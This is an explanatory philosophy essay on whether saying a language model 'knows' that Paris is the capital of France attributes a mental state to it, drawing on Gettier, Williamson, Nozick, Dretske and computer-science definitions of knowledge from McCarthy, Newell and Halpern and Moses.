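# Whether saying that an AI system knows something attributes a mental state to it

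## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A knowledge ascription is a statement that a person or thing knows that something is true. People make such statements about one another and now also about machines. Philosophers disagree about whether these statements attribute mental states to their subjects, meaning conditions of the mind such as believing, wanting or being in pain. The running example here is "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France", said of a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots.

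Someone might deny that this sentence is about a mind for two reasons. One is that the model is software, and perhaps software has no mind. The other would apply equally to a sentence about a schoolteacher. Nobody can know that Paris is the capital of France unless it is. If the French parliament moved the capital to Lyon tonight, the sentence would become false, although nothing inside the model had changed. If an event elsewhere can make a statement false without changing its subject, the statement does not seem to describe the subject's mind, or at least not only that. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, describes the standard view that believing is merely a state of mind and knowing is not, because truth is a non-mental component of knowing. He rejects this view and holds that knowing is a mental state in its own right.

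### Knowing that something is so

The word "knows" has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls knowing that something is the case propositional knowledge, and distinguishes it from acquaintance. Susan has propositional knowledge if she knows that Alyssa is a musician, and acquaintance if she knows Alyssa or Vancouver. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is a skill, and philosophers dispute how skill relates to knowledge of facts. Sentences with "knows whether", "knows who" or "knows what" usually describe propositional knowledge, since knowing what the capital of France is requires knowing that it is Paris. An answer about "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" does not automatically apply to "The model knows French" or "The model knows how to fix the bug".

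Propositional knowledge is factive, meaning that one can know only what is true. Remembering that something is so is also factive, but believing, hoping and fearing are not. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody knows that it is, however many people believe it. Williamson describes a well-informed citizen on the night of Lincoln's assassination who has not yet heard the news from the theatre. The citizen still reasonably believes that Lincoln is President, and reasonably believes that he knows it, but he stopped knowing it when Lincoln died. English usage is further evidence that knowledge is factive. "I guessed incorrectly that he was guilty" is good English, but replacing "guessed" with "knew" produces a contradiction.

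People sometimes say that they "knew" something that turned out false. Fans whose team was far behind may say that they knew it would lose, even though it came back and won in the final seconds. Allan Hazlett used such remarks in 2010 to argue that "knows" is not factive. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) treat them as exaggeration, and that seems the better reading, since a fan would probably back down if asked whether he really knew. Factivity requires only that what is known be true, and something can be true without anyone having established it, as when a coin lands heads and nobody checks.

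### Justified true belief and Gettier's counterexample

The usual starting point for a definition of propositional knowledge has three parts. Someone knows a thing, on this definition, exactly when three conditions hold together:

1. the thing is true;
2. the person believes it; and
3. the person's belief has adequate justification.

A definition like this, with several conditions that must all hold, is called a conjunctive analysis, and each condition is a conjunct. The second conjunct, the belief condition, requires outright belief, which is closer to having settled the matter than to thinking it likely. The third, the justification condition, excludes lucky guesses. Someone who confidently believes, on no basis, that a coin will land tails does not know it even if it does. A belief can be justified even if the believer has never argued for it. Most people know that five plus five is ten,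 though they have never tried to justify that belief and would not know how to begin.

Philosophers often call this the traditional analysis, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its supposed wide acceptance as something of a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled it out were mainly its twentieth-century critics. The most famous of these critics, Edmund Gettier, argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that a person can meet all three conditions without having knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is justified in believing the second too.

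Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is therefore true and justified, but it is not knowledge. It is true because of the coins in his own pocket, and he has no idea how many of those there are. He inferred it from the coins in the pocket of Jones, who will not get the job.

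Philosophers responded with a long series of repairs, some of which add a condition while others replace justification:

- No false steps: the believer must not have inferred the belief from anything false, which deals with Smith but not with a person who takes a perfect robot dog for a real one while a real dog happens to lie hidden nearby.
- Sensitivity: if the thing were false, the person would not believe it.
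- Safety: in all nearby possible situations in which the person believes it, it is true.
- Relevant alternatives: the person can rule out every possibility of error that matters in the circumstances.
- Reliability: the belief came from a process that tends to yield true beliefs.
- Causation: the fact itself caused the belief.
- Absence of luck: the belief is not true merely by luck.
- Skill, or virtue: the belief is true because of the believer's competence, as an archer's shot may hit through skill and not because a second gust of wind undid the first.

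No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that we can construct a counterexample to any added condition that is independent of truth, by starting with a justified false belief that meets the condition and changing the story so that the belief is true by luck. Conditions that tie the belief to the truth, such as causation or skill, avoid this problem but have others. All of these proposals still require the belief to be true, so whichever is right, we have the same reason to doubt that the Paris sentence is purely about a mind.

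### What counts as mental

Philosophers broadly agree on the clear examples of mental states. Williamson lists love, hate, pleasure, pain, and attitudes such as believing, hoping, fearing, wondering, intending and desiring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* includes knowing in its list of mental states, without arguing for its inclusion. A list of examples cannot settle a dispute about one of its members, and many philosophers have looked instead for a mark of the mental, a feature that makes a state mental.

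One proposed mark of mental states is that they are about something, a feature philosophers call intentionality. A belief that Paris is large, for example, is about Paris. Franz Brentano claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena have this feature and nothing else does. Critics object that pains are not obviously about anything, and that words and pictures are about things without being mental. A defender can reply that words and pictures get this feature from the people who use them.

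Other philosophers use consciousness as the criterion for whether a state is mental. Galen Strawson requires conscious experience, while John Searle requires only that the state be available to consciousness. Strawson's criterion has an awkward consequence for beliefs, since either there is something it is like to believe that 5 is a prime number, or the belief is not mental. Some philosophers defend the first option at length.

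Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an example, which it calls simplistic, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. What a creature is made of doesn't matter, so a Martian made of silicon could be in pain if one of its states played that role.

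There may be no single mark of the mental. In *The Five Marks of the Mental*, Pernu (2017) adds free will, purpose and normativity (being subject to standards of correctness) to intentionality and consciousness, and treats all five as symptoms of mentality, not as a definition. Richard Rorty went further, concluding that "mental" refers to no single property because pains and beliefs seem to have nothing in common.

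A language model might well have one of these features and lack another. For instance, it could have internal states that represent Paris without having conscious experience. We don't need to choose a mark yet, because the dispute about "knows" can begin from clear cases of mental states. Believing is one of the clearest, although a strict consciousness criterion would put some beliefs in doubt.

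### Three questions in one

"Does the sentence attribute a mental state?" can mean at least three things. The concept question is whether "knows" expresses a purely mental concept, one made up only of mental elements. The state question is whether knowing is itself a mental state, whatever concept we use to pick it out. The implication question is whether a true knowledge ascription implies that its subject is in some mental state. Epistemologists have often left it unclear which of the first two questions they were asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some compare analysing knowledge to a chemist finding out what a sample contains, others take themselves to be describing the structure of a concept, and many do not specify.

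The same questions apply to statements that have nothing to do with knowledge or AI, such as "Ada believes truly that it is raining." The concept "believes truly" is not purely mental, because "true" makes no reference to a subject. On Williamson's account, believing truly is not a mental state either. It is a hybrid state, which combines a mental state with something outside the mind, in this case a belief with the weather. But the statement does imply that Ada is in a mental state, since she has to believe that it is raining.

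The concept question and the state question can also have different answers. In another example adapted from Williamson, Ada is sad and such that gold is the element with atomic number 79. The part about gold is not mental, so the whole concept is not purely mental. But gold could not have been any other element, so anyone who is sad must also fit the longer description. The two descriptions therefore pick out the same state, sadness, which is mental.

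| Statement | Purely mental concept? | Mental state? | Implies a mental state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada believes that it is raining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ada believes truly that it is raining | No | No | Yes |
| Ada is sad and such that gold is the element with atomic number 79 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ada is standing in the rain | No | No | No |

The table shows this pattern because a yes to the concept question brings a yes to the state question, which in turn brings a yes to the implication question. Williamson counts a state as mental if and only if there could be a purely mental concept of it, so if "knows" is a purely mental concept, knowing is a mental state. And if knowing is a mental state, whoever knows is in one. These inferences don't work in reverse, so showing that "knows" is not a purely mental concept doesn't show whether knowers must have minds. Williamson thinks it would be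 a bizarre coincidence if a non-mental concept of knowing matched a mental state exactly, so in practice the first two answers will probably go together, but that takes a further argument.

The position of a non-mental element in the sentence also matters. "Believes that Paris is the capital of France" can express a purely mental concept even though cities and countries are not mental, because the words after "that" only give the content of the attitude. The trouble with "knows" is that it requires the content to be true.

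Finally, answering yes to the implication question would not prove that any machine has a mind. If knowing implies believing, someone who is sure that language models believe nothing can conclude that the Paris sentence, taken literally, is false.

### The model, and the order of the checks

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, gradually changing the numbers so that the words that actually follow get higher probabilities. To write a reply, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers usually train the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody has to enter "Paris is the capital of France" in a table. Whatever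 leads the model to answer "Paris" when given only the question lies in the numbers that training produced. These normally stay fixed while people use the model, so they would not change if France moved its capital to Lyon.

Anyone judging the Paris sentence should begin with the sense of "knows". In an information sense, a system knows whatever its internal state guarantees to be so, and this may not require belief. If the speaker means more than that, the next step is to test whether each part of a conjunctive analysis of knowledge is mental, and then whether knowledge entails belief. After that, the questions are whether knowing is itself a mental state and whether it is better understood as an ability or a standing. Evidence about how people attribute knowledge is a check on all of these answers. Only then is it worth asking what an analysis can show about machine minds, choosing a definition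 of knowledge that suits language models, and testing a model for belief. The last step is to decide what the sentence attributes to the model.

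## Settling which sense of "knows" is meant

Computer scientists have given "knows" several technical definitions since the 1970s, and someone who writes that a machine knows a fact may mean any of them. They defined the word for practical jobs, such as finding the fault in a program or proving that a network of computers works as intended. Some of the definitions refer to beliefs or goals, but one widely used definition refers to nothing mental, and under it even a simple switch can know things.

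### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed two tests for applying words like "believes" and "knows" to a machine. He considered it legitimate to apply such a word when it expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or how to repair it.

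McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes only three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he defends them partly as a provocation. Such ascriptions are more useful with complicated machines. If a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users, will not run somebody's job, a technician can ask whether the system believes that this user's quota has run out, and can often test the idea while understanding little of how the program works.

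McCarthy judges whole sets of beliefs rather than single ones. The beliefs we ascribe to a machine don't have to be true, but they should include some obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as the machine observes things, and be mostly consistent. The machine should also do what it believes will achieve its goals. Other things being equal, McCarthy prefers to ascribe fewer beliefs, so he ascribes none to stones.

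He says less about knowing. His glossary of mental qualities has entries for intentions, free will and understanding, but none for knowledge in general. He does discuss a thermostat that someone has disconnected from the furnace by cutting the wires. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so might help a person fix it.

The thermostat may not pass McCarthy's own test of legitimacy. Someone who hears that Ada believes the room is too cold can infer that she understands what "too cold" means. McCarthy says we need not suppose this of the thermostat, so the same words convey less about it than about Ada. He would probably reply that he ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and he refuses in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". That reply works only if a thing can have beliefs without understanding what they are about.

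McCarthy counts knowledge as a mental quality, so anyone who follows his usage in saying that the model knows that Paris is the capital of France attributes something mental to it. But we can't use his test to determine what that is, because to apply it we must already know what "knows" expresses about a person, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Newell's knowledge level

Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, defined knowledge itself, and said he had drawn the definition from the way AI researchers already talked. Engineers can describe the same computer as electrical circuits, as logic gates or as a program that handles symbols. Newell added a higher level, which describes only an agent with a body of knowledge, goals and actions it can take. The agent's behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality, under which it selects an action if it knows that the action will lead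 to one of its goals. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour can be computed from this law.

Newell gives the example of someone saying that a chess program can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repetition of positions. He takes this to mean that no amount of processing by the program, as it stands, would lead it to select the move that avoids the tie. Knowledge in this sense is a potential for action, close to an ability, and it covers everything the agent could in principle work out from what it has.

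Newell accepts that an agent, so described, knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and that this is false of people. Someone who has just learned some axioms doesn't know all the theorems that follow from them. He answers that the knowledge level is only an approximation, good for predicting that people can find their way to their own bedrooms but poor for predicting whether they remember a telephone number they have just looked up. Where it fails, we have to look at how the agent processes its symbols.

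Knowledge in Newell's sense need not be true. He says that AI researchers treat all knowledge as open to error, so a philosopher would say they deal only with beliefs. If the French parliament moved the capital to Lyon tonight, the model would still "know", in Newell's sense, that Paris is the capital, as long as ascribing this knowledge to it helped to predict what it did. So the argument that knowing can't be purely mental because it requires truth doesn't apply to this sense.

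Whether Newell's definition contains a mental condition depends on whether goals and rational choice count as mental. He compares his agents to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional systems", whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. But Newell takes the knowledge level to be a real feature of the system, whereas Dennett leaves it to the observer's point of view. A functionalist could well count an agent's goals and choices as mental, while someone who requires consciousness would not. Either way, the definition excludes many things, such as an ordinary mercury thermometer, which pursues no goals and selects no actions. Newell thinks it unclear in what sense a system without rationality could have knowledge.

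### Knowledge without stored sentences

When Newell wrote, many AI researchers tried to give machines knowledge by storing sentences in them. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, described the prevailing view that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language, or if such a sentence follows from the encoded ones by the rules of a suitable logic. He thought this conception of machine knowledge very limited, and contrasted it with the situated automata approach. An automaton is a machine that changes state according to fixed rules, and it is called situated because it operates in an environment. On this approach, what the machine knows depends on how its states relate to those of its environment over time.

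A float switch in a water tank shows the difference. The switch closes when the water lifts the float to a certain mark, and it stores no sentence about water. But if the water must be at the mark or above whenever the switch is closed, a closed switch carries the information that the water is that high. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defined a machine's knowledge by this kind of correlation, so the machine did not need to store formulas as data. An Oxford University web page on their work, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, explains that a designer writes a specification in a logic of knowledge and then compiles it into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions.

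### The information sense

Computer scientists who study networks arrived at much the same idea. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit Rosenschein and another computer scientist, Cynthia Dwork, with having independently suggested versions of it to them. They deny that there is one correct answer to the question of what a processor knows. For some purposes it makes sense to say that a processor knows only what is explicitly in its database, and for others that it knows whatever it could deduce. The definition they mainly use is different from both, and it needs three terms. A run is one complete possible history of the system. A point is a moment in a run. A component's local state is the information inside the component at a point, such as the contents of its memory. Then:

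> A component knows p at a point if and only if p is true at every possible point where the component has the same local state.

In the information sense of "knows", a component knows p at point x exactly when p is true at every possible point y for which s(y) = s(x), where s(x) is the component's local state at x. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) gives the definition in nearly this form. Halpern and Moses allow other choices in place of the local state, such as the component's whole history. The same definition appears in the 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, as *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* recounts, and it remains in use. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024) applies it to vehicles approaching a junction, whose local states combine a memory with readings from sensors such as GPS, lidar or radar. The notes to the University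 of Washington's *Lecture 9* (2026) list Halpern and Moses as optional reading.

Knowledge in the information sense is factive. If a component knows p at the present point, then p is true at every possible point where the component has the local state it has now. The present point is one of those points, so p is true at present.

A component also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If it knows p, then p is true at every possible point with the same local state. If q follows from p, q is true at those points too, so the component knows q. This holds even if the component can't reason. Mathematical truths hold at every point, so every component knows all of them. Even a float switch knows whether a given 400-digit number is prime. Halpern and Moses point out that even a processor whose local state never changed would know every fact that is true at all points of the system.

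The definition also has the odd result that a component always knows whether it knows something. This is because all the points that share a component's local state have the same set of matching points, so the component knows the same things at all of them. People certainly do not always know when they don't know something. Logicians call the system of rules for this kind of knowledge S5.

The definition uses a local state, a set of possible points, and the truth of p, none of which is mental. Logicians did begin with an idea that sounds more mental. In the textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge*, an agent knows more the fewer worlds it considers possible, and considering is normally something that minds do. But when Halpern and Moses write that a processor considers a point possible, they mean only that nothing in the processor's view distinguishes that point from the present one. *Anonymity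 and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* makes no assumptions about the precise nature of the local state, and *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) suggests that for a simple machine it can just be the machine's state. Fagin and colleagues say that their account applies equally well to sensors, robots and people. Saying that a system knows something in the information sense therefore does not imply that the system is in any mental state.

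Fagin and colleagues also call this notion of knowledge external. The knowledge belongs to the designer's description of the system, so a component can't use it to answer questions. The float switch, for example, can't answer questions about the water or prime numbers.

### A temperature sensor

A heating controller receives readings from a sensor that rounds the temperature to the nearest even degree. The sensor never fails, and the controller's local state is the latest reading, which is 20. The sensor gives this reading whenever the temperature is between 19 and 21 degrees. The temperature is therefore above 18 at every possible point with a reading of 20, so the controller knows that it is above 18. The controller does not know that the temperature is at least 20, even if it is actually 20.6, because the reading would also be 20 at 19.5 degrees.

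Now suppose that the sensor could develop a fault that makes it stick at 20. The possible points with a reading of 20 now include some where the room is freezing and others where it is sweltering. The controller no longer knows that the temperature is above 18, or anything else about the temperature except what is true at every point of the system, such as that the room is not colder than absolute zero. This is so even if the sensor is working perfectly, because the possibility of the fault is enough.

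The controller regains some of this knowledge if it has a memory. Suppose its local state includes the previous reading, 22, from a minute ago, and the temperature can't change by more than one degree a minute. The sensor had not stuck at 20 when it read 22, so the temperature was then between 21 and 23 and must now be between 20 and 24. The controller therefore knows that the temperature is at least 20, which it did not know with a perfect sensor and no memory.

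In each version, what the controller knows depends on which runs the person analysing the system counts as possible. An engineer who leaves the fault out of the model will say that the controller knows that the room is above 18 degrees, and one who includes it will say that it doesn't. Both apply the definition correctly. In everyday speech, most of us would say that someone who reads 20 on a working thermometer knows roughly how warm it is, even though thermometers sometimes stick. Relevant-alternatives accounts of knowledge can explain this, because they don't require the person to rule out remote possibilities of error. In the information sense, however, even a remote possibility counts unless the analyst has left it out.

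### Does the model's state guarantee that Paris is the capital?

The information sense gives awkward results for the Paris sentence. Suppose the model's local state is the numbers that training produced and the text it is processing. If the possible points include one where parliament has just moved the capital to Lyon, the local state may be the same there, and then the model does not know that Paris is the capital. An analyst could avoid this by counting only runs in which the capital is always Paris. The statement would then be true at every point in the system, so the model would know it, but so would a float switch.

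In a more interesting setup, the capital can differ from run to run, each run starts before the model's training, and the capital does not move afterwards. The model then knows that Paris is the capital if no run with a different capital could have led to the same local state. This condition is demanding, because a single possible run in which the capital was Lyon but the training text wrongly gave it as Paris could make it fail.

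A model might meet this condition and never answer "Paris", or answer "Paris" every time without meeting it, because the condition concerns what the model's state guarantees and not what the model does. So a speaker who cites the model's answers to support the Paris sentence is probably not using "knows" in the information sense. The speaker may be using it in something like Newell's sense, in a sense defined for language models, or in the same sense as when we say that a schoolteacher knows it.

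### Telling the senses apart

| Sense | A system knows p when | Must p be true? | Mental condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's | "knows" conveys the same about it as about a person | Left open | Whatever the ordinary word has |
| Newell's | ascribing p to it, along with goals, lets an observer work out what it will do | No | Goals and rational choice, if these are mental |
| Stored sentence | its memory contains p, or sentences from which p follows | Storage alone does not ensure it | None |
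| Information | p is true at every possible point where its local state is the same | Yes | None |

Authors often don't say which sense they are using, but a reader can usually work it out. An author who allows a system to know something false, for example by writing that a program's knowledge contains errors, is using Newell's sense or the stored-sentence sense. References to runs, local states or indistinguishable points indicate the information sense, as does the letter K with a subscript for the component. An author who says that a system knows some axioms but not a theorem that follows from them can't be using the information sense.

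Halpern and Moses give a typical remark by network designers: once the sender of a packet (a small unit of data) receives the acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. This fits the information sense, because the packet has arrived in every possible run where the sender has the acknowledgement. McCarthy asks when a traveller might legitimately complain that a machine knows he wants a trip to Boston, and can book it, but refuses. The traveller is describing the machine as one might describe an unhelpful clerk, and the information sense would capture very little of his complaint.

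The word "believes" in a definition of knowledge does not always refer to a mental state. Halpern and Moses also offer a more general definition, in which a theorist assigns each processor a set of facts that it "believes". This can be any set that depends only on the processor's history, so the definition places no requirement on the processor's mind. The processors have knowledge if everything they "believe" in this way is always true.

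Mistakes happen when an argument starts with one sense and finishes with another. For example:

1. The network's state guarantees that p, so the network knows that p.
2. Whoever knows that p believes that p.
3. So the network believes that p.

The first step is true in the information sense. The second may be true in the ordinary sense, but it is false in the information sense, because a float switch can know the water level in that sense without having beliefs about it. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. It is just as bad to argue that because a float switch knows things and has no mind, a schoolteacher's knowing that Paris is the capital of France implies nothing about the teacher's mind.

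Other confusions have practical consequences. A patient might read that a medical program "knows" that a drug is safe in pregnancy and conclude that the drug is safe, when the programmers meant only that the program acts on that assumption. An eavesdropper may have an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it. If only one message could have produced the encrypted text, the eavesdropper knows the message in the information sense, even if working it out would take a million years. Halpern and Moses recognise this limitation and say that the definition of knowledge often has to take account of computing power when knowledge is supposed to match what a processor can do. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) finds the information-based definition powerful for systems of many agents but problematic for human operators, and modifies it for them.

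The simplest safeguard is to replace every "knows" in an argument with its intended definition. The second step above then becomes the claim that whoever is in a state that guarantees p also believes p, which hardly anyone would accept.

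## Testing whether each part of the analysis is mental

Suppose the speaker uses "knows" of the model in the same sense as of a schoolteacher. The conjunctive analysis then suggests a quick way to find out whether the Paris sentence is purely about a mind: go through the conjuncts and see whether each one is mental. The standard view is that truth fails this test and that "knows" fails with it. As an argument, this has three premises and a conclusion:

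1. The concept of knowing something consists of believing it, its being true, and some further condition such as justification.
2. A concept that joins several others with "and" is mental only if every one of them is mental.
3. The concept of truth is not mental.
4. So the concept of knowing is not mental.

The first premise makes truth a component of the concept of knowledge. This is stronger than the claim that we can know only truths, which nearly everyone accepts.

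### The rule for conjunctions

Williamson's second premise is a general rule that a conjunctive concept is mental if and only if each of its conjuncts is. A single non-mental conjunct therefore makes the whole concept non-mental, just as a slice of ham makes a meal non-vegetarian. This applies even when the conjunct adds nothing, like the clause about gold in "sad and such that gold is the element with atomic number 79". Williamson says that the rule holds in one reasonable sense of "mental", which we might express as "purely mental".

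Williamson's reason for the third premise is that "true" makes no reference to a subject. Believing and hoping need someone to do them, whereas the proposition that Everest is higher than K2 can be true without anyone thinking about it. We can turn truth into a description of Ada, but only an odd one, such as "is such that it is raining", which fits the Eiffel Tower equally well when it is raining. Some philosophers have tied truth more closely to minds. Charles Peirce explained it as the opinion that all investigators are fated to agree on in the end. Even on his account, the truth of what Ada believes would depend on the investigators' minds and not especially on hers.

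The rule does not cover words inside the that-clause, even the word "true", since they only give the content of the attitude. "Ada believes that it is true that it is raining" can be true when it is not raining. "Ada believes truly that it is raining" cannot, because "truly" is outside the that-clause and requires that it is raining.

Whether believing truly is a mental state also depends on what is believed. "Believes truly that five plus five is ten" is not a mental concept, because it contains the non-mental concept of truth. But five plus five could not have been anything other than ten, so, as with gold and its atomic number, the extra condition doesn't change which state the phrase refers to. Believing truly that five plus five is ten is simply believing it, which is a mental state. Williamson therefore restricts his claim that believing truly is not a mental state to ordinary propositions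 about the environment that could have been false. Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, sets aside another special case, beliefs about minds. If Ada believes truly that she is in pain, what makes her belief true is itself a mental state. Neither exception applies to the Paris sentence, because France could have had another capital and a capital is not a state of anyone's mind.

### Four analyses put to the test

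In the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, belief is mental and truth is not. Justification may or may not be mental, depending on how it is understood. Nagel notes that some philosophers understand it in mental terms, for example as a matter of the reasons the person has. On that view, justified belief would be purely mental, but justified true belief still would not.

Reliabilists replace justification with a reliable process of forming beliefs. The process may take place entirely in the believer's head, but its reliability usually also depends on the surroundings. Trusting road signs is reliable in most places, but not in a county where pranksters have turned the signs round.

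Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowing is a matter of tracking the truth. On his account, someone knows p when:

1. p is true;
2. the person believes p;
3. if p were not true, the person would not believe it; and
4. if p were true, the person would believe it.

Nozick's fourth condition is that the person would still believe p if circumstances were slightly different and p were still true. This requires more than p being true and the person believing it. In his example, newspapers report that a dictator has been killed, and later all of them falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick thought we would hesitate to say that this man knows the dictator was killed, since he would have stopped believing it if he had picked up a later edition.

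Nozick also had to hold fixed how the person forms the belief. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine, and she would believe them. She still knows that he is well, because she is looking at him.

On Fred Dretske's account, also from 1981, a person knows that something is so when the information that it is so causes or sustains the person's belief. A signal carries this information if, given what the receiver already knows, it raises the probability that the thing is so from less than 1 to 1. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if nothing else could have made it ring, but not if damp wiring sometimes sets it off. This is close to the information sense of "knows", but Dretske also requires a belief. A float switch may carry information about the water level, but on his account it knows nothing unless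 it has beliefs.

| Condition | Where it appears | Purely mental? |
|---|---|---|
| The person believes p | All four analyses | Yes |
| p is true | Justified true belief, reliabilism, Nozick | No |
| The belief is justified | Justified true belief | Disputed |
| The belief comes from a process that tends to yield truths | Reliabilism | No |
| If p were not true, the person would not believe it | Nozick | No |
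| If p were true, the person would believe it | Nozick | No |
| The information that p causes or sustains the belief | Dretske | No |

Each analysis has at least one non-mental condition, so by the rule none of them yields a mental concept. Dretske has no separate truth condition, because he takes a probability of 1 to guarantee truth, but his probability condition is itself non-mental because it connects the signal to the fact, not to anyone's mind. Nozick's last two conditions mention belief, but they are non-mental because they also mention the fact outside any that-clause. Williamson adds that the argument extends to analyses that use logical connectives other than "and".

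These conditions can be hard to check for a language model, and checking them takes more than looking inside the model. Nozick's third condition is an example. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training text would have reflected the move, and the model would presumably have learned "Lyon". If France had moved it last night, the model would still answer "Paris". To decide which of these possibilities matters, we have to think about French politics and when the model's training ended.

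### The opposite conclusion from the same rule

Williamson accepts the rule and agrees that truth is not mental, so he accepts that no concept with "true" as a conjunct is mental. But he thinks "knows" is a mental concept, so he concludes that "true" is not one of its conjuncts. On his view, the argument's first premise is false, and every analysis of the standard kind is wrong about the concept.

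Under the rule, "knows" can't both be a mental concept and have truth as a conjunct. Which claim to give up depends on how well each is supported. Williamson's main reason for thinking that "knows" is a mental concept is that knowing closely resembles the examples from which we learn what "mental" means.

The usual reason for the second is that knowing requires truth, and probably belief, so something further ought to turn true belief into knowledge. Williamson calls this a fallacy. Everything red is coloured, but the only conditions we can find to add to being coloured to get being red already mention red, such as "red if coloured". Similarly, if Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, then Twain weighs no more than Clemens, but nobody supposes that we understand being identical to something as weighing no more than it and meeting an extra condition. One thing can require another without containing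 it, so the fact that knowing requires truth does not establish the first premise.

Williamson also points to the record of failed analyses of knowledge since Gettier. He thinks even a successful analysis would leave it puzzling why we care so much about the difference between knowing and not knowing, because it is hard to see why a sprawling list of conditions should matter that much to us.

The repeated failure to analyse "knows" is decent evidence against the first premise, but it does little to show that "knows" is mental. Williamson himself says that attempts to analyse "causes" have gone no better, and causing is not a mental concept. He also concedes that his account does not strictly rule out a list of conditions that all and only knowers meet, only that the concept of knowing consists of such a list.

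Pérez Otero (2020), in *Williamson on Defining Knowledge*, objects to the backwards argument. Williamson's theory of mental states and concepts is supposed to give us a reason to reject the traditional analyses beyond their poor record. Pérez Otero replies that the theory does this only by explaining too much, since it places implausible limits on how people could use concepts and words. An invented case shows what such a limit might be. Suppose speakers of some language teach their children that "zin" means "believes truly and with good reason", and use it as we use "knows", to explain people's actions and to decide whom to ask for directions. Under the rule, "zin" cannot express a mental concept, however they use it to talk about minds. If Pérez Otero is right, the record of failed analyses is the only evidence of this kind against defining knowledge in the traditional way. Pérez Otero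 adds that Williamson's own, non-traditional definition of knowledge is also at risk.

A further difficulty is that, by Williamson's own account, the rule applies to purely mental concepts. The likeness between knowing and believing may show only that knowing is mental in some looser sense, as vegetable soup is vegetable even though it contains salt and water. A defender of the traditional analysis could accept that and still keep truth as a conjunct. Williamson answers that knowing is mental in every reasonable sense of the word, and that no stricter sense would divide it into a mental part and a non-mental part. Defenders of the traditional analysis deny this, so the backwards argument will mostly persuade people who already agree with him.

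### Homicide and sunburn

The argument so far has been about concepts, but Nagel describes a comparison that supports a similar conclusion about states and events. Homicide, as she uses the word, requires an intention to kill, which is mental. (Lawyers use "homicide" more broadly, and "murder" may be closer to what she means.) Homicide also requires a death, which is not a state of the killer's mind, so it is not a mental event. On the orthodox view, knowledge is a similar composite, with belief corresponding to the intention and truth to the death. Nagel attributes this view to most philosophers and goes on to argue that they are mistaken.

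The comparison with murder is persuasive for anyone who already thinks that knowledge is a composite, but it gives no reason to think so. We can identify the parts of a murder separately, since someone can intend to kill without causing a death, or cause a death without intending to. Philosophers have not managed to say what all the parts of knowledge are.

Patrick Rysiew gives a different reply, which is that adding an outside factor to a mental state does not always make the result non-mental. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A hot stove might damage the skin in just the same way, but that burn would not be sunburn. Knowledge might likewise be a condition of the mind that has to stand in the right relation to a fact.

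Perception may be an example of a mental state that depends on something outside the subject. Nagel reports that philosophers and psychologists widely agree that perceptions are mental states, yet Ada can't see the Eiffel Tower unless it is there. A defender of the homicide comparison will answer that only Ada's visual experience is mental, and that she could also have it in a hallucination. The dispute then shifts from how concepts are put together to whether a mental state can depend on things outside the subject, which is a large part of the state question.

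### A problem about "believes"

The argument assumes that belief, unlike truth, passes the test. But some philosophers have defined mental words entirely in non-mental vocabulary, and if they are right, belief may fail it too.

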